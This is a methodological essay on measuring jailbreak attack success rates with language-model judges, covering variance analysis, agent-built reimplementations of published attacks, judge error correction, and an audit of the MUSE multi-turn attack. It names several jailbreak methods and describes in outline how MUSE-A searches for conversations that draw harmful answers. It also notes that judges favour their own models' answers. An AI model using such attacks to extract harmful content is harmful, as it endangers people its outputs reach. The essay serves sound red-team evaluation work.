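These calculations belong to generalizability theory, which researchers in educational and language testing developed to separate the effects of examiners, tasks and occasions on a score. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to language-model judges. The researcher lists the conditions that could reasonably have been different, called facets, and collects scores under several versions of each. A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variance components. A decision study (D-study) uses them to predict the error of other designs. For J judges and R runs on a fixed set of prompts,

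error variance = judge/J + run/R + interaction/(J × R).

In the two-judge example, one judge and one run give a standard error of 8.5 points. Adding four runs leaves it at 8.5, while adding a second judge to a single run reduces it to 6.0. This is the error in estimating the average verdict of all similar judges, and that average may be far from the true rate.

Whether to count the variance between judges as error depends on the claim. If the two judges represent a larger group that the evaluator could have used, they are a random facet and their disagreement is error. If the claim is only about the rate that the first judge would give, the judge is fixed, and the standard error for five runs returns to 0.35 points. Both standard errors are correct, but a paper that reports 0.35 should name the judge in its claim.

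Kishore illustrates the theory with simulated data, in which three language models score 120 short texts by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree at 0.91 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The generalizability coefficient is lower because it counts models and wordings as sources of error, and measures the share of the variance due to lasting differences between texts. It is only 0.74 for a single score and 0.78 for five runs of one model with one wording. Four scores from two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88 and cost less than the five runs.

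The simulated models are also deliberately biased to score longer texts higher than people do. The bias doesn't show up in any of the reliability figures, and the models' average score still correlates at 0.88 with the human scores. Kishore finds the bias by subtracting the human scores from the models' scores and checking whether the difference grows with length. The same check works on a jailbreak judge if people have labelled some of the responses.

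Zhu and colleagues use variance components to find a way of including several judges without collecting more verdicts. They assign the judges to questions in rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share. With five verdicts per question in both cases, using a single judge gave a different top-ranked model from the full panel's in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for rotation. Rotation cancels each judge's average leniency relative to the panel, but any bias that the whole panel shares remains. In a jailbreak test, rotation would also give every run the same mix of judges. The run-to-run standard deviation would then be small however much the judges disagreed, so the evaluator should also report each judge's results separately.

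### Having another team rebuild the pipeline

Changing one part of the pipeline at a time can miss an error that the evaluator builds into every version, such as a misreading of how an attack works. Another team that starts from the published description may not make the same mistake.

Fang and colleagues did this for 30 published attacks, using AI agents as the second team. One agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, another wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan. The agents could consult the original code for 22 attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. The researchers then ran each program, using the original paper's requests, target model and judge where possible.

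On average, the rebuilt attacks had an ASR 0.26 points above the published one. The average difference is this small because positive and negative errors cancel. Of the 30 attacks, 14 came out above the published rate, by 92.5 points in total, 14 came out below it, by 84.8 points in total, and two matched it exactly. The net difference is 7.7 points, which divided by 30 gives 0.26.

The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error, is 5.7 points, and the individual gaps range from −16 to +20. Three of the printed gaps don't match the printed rates, and correcting them raises the mean to 5.9. In a lay summary of *Jailbreak Foundry*, the researchers write that the rebuilt attacks "usually" matched the published rates. Eighteen of the 30 attacks were within five points, and six were off by more than ten.

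Chance could produce gaps of this size. Suppose each rate came from 50 prompts, which would fit the 17 rebuilt rates that are even whole percentages. At a true rate of 80%, each rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. The gap between two independent rates then has a standard error of 8.0 points and an average absolute size of 6.4 points. Repeating the calculation at each attack's own rate gives an expected mean absolute gap of about 5.0 points, which is most of the gap Fang and colleagues observed.

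Chance contributes less if the original and rebuilt attacks used the same prompts, because the difficulty of the prompts then cancels. If outcomes were as steady as in the worked example, two evaluations of the same 50 prompts would differ by only 1.8 points on average. The real figure probably lies between these two cases. If it is near the higher one, a fault that lowered one attack's ASR by ten points would usually look like chance.

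The repair process also affected the mean gap. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and revised the program. This happened for six attacks, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Attacks far above the published rate were not reviewed this way. Without the repairs, the overall mean gap would have been about −1.5 points. Checking large gaps in both directions would be fairer, especially since the researchers attribute the largest excess, 20 points, partly to stronger retries. That rebuilt attack may be better than the original, but it is a different pipeline.

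For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built with and without access to the original code:

| Attack | Published ASR | Built from the paper only | Built from the paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |

The researchers report average success rates of 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, against a published average of 77.0%. (The rows above give slightly different averages.) The code matters for complicated attacks because papers often leave out default settings, retries and the exact format of prompts. It raised the average success rate, but for four of the five attacks, the version built from the paper alone came closer to the published rate. These five are not typical, because the researchers chose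 them partly for their large gains.

A low success rate can also reflect the second team's skill. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planning agent's language model with another, the rebuilt GTA attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planning agent, it was 94%. Reading the code can help separate such mistakes from other causes. In a manual comparison with the original code, the rebuilt ReNeLLM attack scored 13 out of 16 for faithfulness and kept the basic method, but its success rate was 13.5 percentage points too high.

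A matching ASR would still not show that the published rate is correct. If both teams use the same judge, both rates contain its errors, and if the second team copies the original code, it may copy its bugs. The second team should therefore write its own program and choose its own judge before it sees the code or the published rate. If the results differ, the teams can exchange saved material to find out why. Suppose the first team reports 53% and the second 41%. If the second team's judge also gives 41% on the first team's responses, the difference comes from the judges. If it gives 53%, the difference arose before judging, and the teams can exchange attack prompts next.

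## Deciding what a small standard deviation supports

A small standard deviation supports two conclusions: the parts of the pipeline that the evaluator redrew add little random error, and a new run under the same conditions should land close to the earlier ones. A developer who repeats a test after every update needs to know how much the success rate varies when the model hasn't changed. With the worked example's standard deviation of 0.79 points, two single runs of an unchanged pipeline would differ by more than 3.1 points only about one time in 20. A larger change after an update therefore probably has a cause other than chance.

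Neither conclusion concerns the distance between the measured rate and the true rate.

### Why low spread is almost no evidence about bias

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A reader should multiply their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

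Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a pipeline overstates the true rate by 13 points, then learns that five runs had a standard deviation of 0.79. A constant bias shifts all five results by the same amount, so this standard deviation is equally probable with or without the bias. The reader should therefore still think the chance is even.

In practice the ratio is only near 1, because some judges' mistakes vary from run to run. If the worked example's judge made its mistakes at random, the standard deviation would be at least 2.6 points, and a measured value of 0.79 would be up to 18 times less probable than in a steady pipeline. Suppose half of all biased judges make mistakes at random, the other half repeat the same mistakes every run, and unbiased pipelines are always steady. The small standard deviation would then lower the probability of bias from 50% to about 35%.

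Most judges probably repeat their verdicts too often to produce even that much change. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, reran two sets of 100 attack prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature 0 and got identical text every time. The judge changed its verdict on three responses in one set and seven in the other, and each set's attack success rate moved by one point. A judge this consistent will repeat most of its mistakes in the next run.

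Human labels are much stronger evidence. Suppose someone labels 20 responses as harmless, and the judge marked five of them as harmful. This result is about 5,500 times as probable with an FPR of 25% as with one of 2%.

### Faults that a small standard deviation can reveal or rule out

A small standard deviation is evidence against intermittent faults. Suppose a server fault lowers a run's ASR by ten points. If it affects half of all runs at random, the chance that it affects all five runs or none is only 1 in 16, so five close results are fairly good evidence against it. If it affects one run in five, it will miss all five runs 33% of the time, and the evaluator would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

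A standard deviation can also be implausibly low. If the worked example's only unstable prompts were ten with an even chance of success, all five runs would produce the same number of successes about one time in 600, so a standard deviation of zero would be a reason to look for cached responses or a reused seed. The smallest possible value above zero is 0.22 points, when four runs match and the fifth differs by one success. If a paper with 200 prompts and five runs reported 0.1, that figure would have to be something else, such as a standard error.

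Low spread is normal when an attack almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Zhang and colleagues twice measured an ASR of 0% for one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no verdict changed. Most of the responses were identical because a filter in front of the model returned the same refusals and empty text.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the standard deviation to score an attack's stability. They used each of 13 attacks to generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and took a low score to mean that an attack is "more reliably effective". The standard deviation is meaningful here only alongside the success rate, because ten failures give the same score of zero as ten successes, and one success in ten gives the same score as nine. Best-of-N had the lowest average success rate of the 13 attacks across ten models, 18.1%, but a fairly good stability score of 0.16. ReNeLLM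 had the highest success rate, 66.6%, and the worst stability score, 0.44.

### Does a shared bias cancel in a comparison?

Evaluators often reply that they only want to compare two systems, and that a judge's bias cancels if the same judge scores both. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) makes this argument for its panel of five judges, calling the panel "a constant rather than a confound" in comparisons between models.

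The argument is partly right. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

Subtracting one system's expected ASR from the other's cancels the false positives that would occur even if both systems were perfectly safe. It leaves the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.70 in the worked example. A second system with a true rate of 30% would have an expected ASR of 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 46%, compared with 53% for the first. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, but the order is correct, as it will be on average for any judge with a TPR above its FPR.

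The smaller gap matters most to someone who wants to show that two systems are equally safe, or to measure how much a defence helps. It is also harder to detect, so if the random error stays the same, the evaluator needs about twice as many prompts (1/0.7²) to distinguish the two systems as clearly as with a perfect judge.

Zhang and colleagues show how much the measured gap can depend on the judge. They compared attack success with and without an unrelated picture that activates a defence called ECSO. For one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the defence lowered the ASR by 46 points, from 59% to 13%, when GPT-5 nano scored the responses. When GPT-5 mini scored the same stored responses, the ASR fell by 29 points, from 39% to 10%.

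Across the whole study, switching the judge to GPT-5 mini lowered the ASR of undefended systems by an average of 12.3 points, but lowered rates near zero by at most 2 points. This difference between the judges mostly scaled with the rate, so it does not cancel when one rate is subtracted from another, as a constant bias would. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to compare absolute rates from different judges. They also write that the disagreement "does not touch" their comparisons, which is true of the direction of the effects but not of their size.

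### When the errors are unequal

The order can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the systems. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems with the same true rate have expected ASRs of 46% and 60%, although the judge is equally accurate on both. Its error rates must then be:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy at a true rate of 50% | 80% | 80% |
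| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones, and both differences make B look worse. B's expected ASR would equal A's only if B's true rate fell to 27%.

Now suppose an evaluator runs each system five times and gets a standard deviation of 0.8 points for both. The t statistic, which is the difference between the means divided by its standard error, is

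t = (60 − 46) / (0.8 × √(1/5 + 1/5)) = 14 / 0.51 ≈ 28.

If the two pipelines had the same long-run average, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a billion. The difference is statistically significant, but the judge caused all of it. With 20 runs per system, the t statistic would be about 55. With two separate sets of 200 prompts, allowing for the choice of prompts reduces it to about 2.8, which is still significant at the usual 5% level. A significance test can show that the measured rates differ by more than chance would explain, but not that the systems differ in safety.

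A much smaller difference between the judge's error rates on the two systems would be enough to produce a significant gap. With five runs per system and a standard deviation of 0.8, a gap of 1.2 points is significant. If both systems have a true rate of 40% and the judge has the same TPR on both, a two-point difference in FPR produces a gap of that size. To measure the difference in FPR to within two points when both rates are near 25%, people would have to label about 3,600 harmless responses from each system. Five runs can therefore detect gaps far smaller than people are likely to be able to distinguish from judge error.

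Unequal errors also occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a test of three judges on 20 pairs of AI agent versions. The judge's errors differed significantly between the two versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons. If the errors had been equal, only about 1% of comparisons would have shown a significant difference. The judges still ranked all 35 agents roughly correctly, so unequal errors are a bigger problem for close comparisons than for broad rankings. The rates may be different for jailbreaks, since this test used agent tasks.

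Judges may also favour certain systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), 12 models judged 1,460 pairs of answers from a public voting site, and most favoured their own answers and those of related models. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

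Using the same panel of judges for every target model doesn't guarantee the same error rate for each model. In the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, an attack counted as successful if at least four of the five judges called the response harmful. Over the same 6,840 attempts, the share of responses that individual judges called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. The rule was the same for every target model, but the panel could still have misjudged one model's responses more often than another's.

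The solution is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system and correct each system's ASR with that system's rates. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for B. Using A's error rates for both would give B a corrected ASR of 73% and widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. In 59 of 60 cases in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, correcting the new version's rate with the old version's error rates was worse than not correcting it.

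Correcting each system separately is less precise. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses from each system, uncertainty from the labels alone would give the corrected difference between A and B a standard error of about 6.5 points. This is 13 times the 0.51 in the t-test, and a much better measure of how precisely the evaluator knows the difference in safety.

### Auditing a published result

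In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MUSE-A, which searches for a conversation that leads the target model to answer a harmful request. They ran it five times on each of five models, using requests from JailbreakBench, and described the low standard deviations as "confirming the robustness of our results". We can check this claim by following the pipeline in order.

| Target model | Mean ASR | Printed standard deviation | With n − 1 | Standard error for new requests |
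|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2% | 1.17 | 1.30 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.2% | 1.47 | 1.64 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 1.79 | 2.00 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.2 |

The last two columns, in percentage points, are calculated from the published figures. Those figures are consistent with whole-number percentages and standard deviations calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four. For example, Qwen2.5's figures match results of 68%, 69%, 69%, 69% and 70%. Dividing by four would raise every standard deviation by only 12%. The runs agree closely, and another run on Llama 3 8B under the same conditions would probably give between 18% and 26%.

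The attacking model ran at temperature 1 and the target model at temperature 0, so the trials probably differ mainly in the conversations that the search found. Every trial used the same attacking model. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with a smaller one, the ASR on Llama 3 8B fell from 22.2% to 15.4%, a drop of about five times the standard deviation. They claim that MUSE-A beats two earlier attacks, but some of its advantage may come from a difference in attacking models. MUSE-A used a model without safety training, while their appendix names GPT-4o as the attacking model for the earlier attacks. They also don't report repeated trials for those attacks.

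The whole-number percentages are consistent with testing on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. With that many requests, the standard error for new requests of the same kind is about 4 points on Llama 3 8B, seven times the standard error from the five runs (0.58). The choice of request set affects the result even more. Five runs of the same attack on the same model gave 35.8% on HarmBench, which differs from the JailbreakBench result by 13.6 points.

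Claude's standard deviation is low mostly because its success rate is low. The printed figures mean that two trials had one success each and three trials had two. For two successes in 100 requests, the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%, so the five results are little evidence of whether the attack would succeed on 1% or 5% of new requests.

GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe), and a score below 5 counted as a success. The scoring instructions describe a score of 3 or 4 as a high risk that the response "may be controversial or misleading", which is a much broader criterion than useful help with a harmful request. GPT-4o was also one of the target models, so it judged its own responses.

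To check the judge, three people labelled 500 responses. The judge's accuracy was 88.8%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, was 87.98%. If both figures come from the same 500 verdicts, they imply 56 mistakes, 205 correctly recognised harmful responses and 239 correctly recognised harmless ones. They don't determine how many of the mistakes were false positives:

| The 56 mistakes | TPR | FPR | Corrected ASR for Llama 3 8B |
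|---|---|---|---|
| All false positives | 100% | 19.0% | 4% |
| Half of each | 88.0% | 10.5% | 15% |
| All missed successes | 78.5% | 0% | 28% |

The same published accuracy is therefore compatible with corrected rates 24 points apart. The correction assumes one judged response per request and the same error rates as in the labelled sample, and neither assumption is safe. For example, Claude's ASR of 1.6% rules out an FPR of 10% or 19% on its responses. Yan and colleagues also used the 500 labels to choose the threshold of 5, so the accuracy at that threshold may be slightly too high. They could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of false positives for each target model.

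Each conversation had at most five turns, but the full attempt budget was larger because the search could simulate several conversations for each request, and the judge checked a new answer to the original request after every turn. The researchers don't give the number of simulations. They report an average of 12 model calls per successful attack on Llama 3 8B. This average excludes calls spent on requests that never succeeded.

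The missing number affects how accurate the judge has to be. If the search allowed ten conversations of five turns, the judge would have up to 50 chances to make a mistake. An FPR of 0.5% per response would then produce an ASR of 22%, about the rate for Llama 3 8B, on a model that never gave a harmful answer. The figure of ten conversations is invented, and Claude's low rate shows that the judge can't have an FPR this high on every model. But the judge's verdicts also guided the search, which makes false positives more likely to end up in the count.

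The 500 human labels are a real check on the judge, and the labellers agreed well (kappa of 0.78). Yan and colleagues report no second judge for the final responses and no reimplementation by another team. *MT-JailBench* (2026), an independent test of similar attacks, shows why a second judge would help. Success rates fell when three judges had to agree, most of all for two attacks whose own judges were more permissive. One of these was Chain of Attack, which Yan and colleagues use for comparison. They scored it with their own judge, so the success rate they report for it may not fall by the same amount.

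The easiest next step would be to read the 143 successful conversations in the paper's main JailbreakBench results, along with a random sample of the failures.

### A results statement with two uncertainties

Existing advice covers much of what a good results statement needs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend storing the judge's version, instructions and success threshold, keeping the outcome of every request, and disclosing whether the judge used for the reported result also guided the attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026), Monteuuis and colleagues' study of why success rates vary, adds confidence intervals and the number of harmful verdicts required, both during the attack's search and in the final evaluation. These additions omit the judge's TPR and FPR, so a paper could provide all of them and still report a rate with a 13-point bias.

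A better statement gives one figure for the random uncertainty and another for the systematic uncertainty. For the worked example, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses, it could read as follows. (The details of the set-up are invented.)

> After correction for judge errors, the attack succeeded on an estimated 40% of harmful requests, ± 9.7 points (random) ± 7.7 points (systematic). Both are 95% ranges, and together they give ± 12.4 points. The random part covers the choice of 200 requests and the variation between five runs. Each run repeated the attack's search and drew new responses at temperature 1. The requests, judge, server and dated model version stayed the same, and all runs took place on one day. The systematic part covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Two people labelled responses to this attack from this model without seeing the judge's verdicts.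 The judge's TPR was 95% (interval 89% to 98%) and its FPR 25% (18% to 34%). Before correction, the mean ASR was 53.0%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.79 points (n − 1). We allowed one response per request and counted specific, usable help with the original request as success. The judge did not guide the attack. The ranges do not cover mistakes in the human labels, other model settings or requests of a different kind. No other team has rebuilt the pipeline.

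Both ranges come from the variance calculation for the corrected rate. The standard error from prompts and runs is 3.46/0.70 = 4.9 points, and the standard error from the labels is √(6.75 + 0.76)/0.70 = 3.9 points. Multiplying each by 1.96 gives 9.7 and 7.7 points. The error from the labels counts as systematic because all five runs share it.

A comparison needs such a statement for each system.

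Reporting the random and systematic parts separately also helps the evaluator decide what to do next. Even unlimited further runs would reduce the random part only from 9.7 to 9.6 points, while doubling the number of requests would reduce it to 6.8. Doubling the number of labels would reduce the systematic part from 7.7 to 5.4 points.
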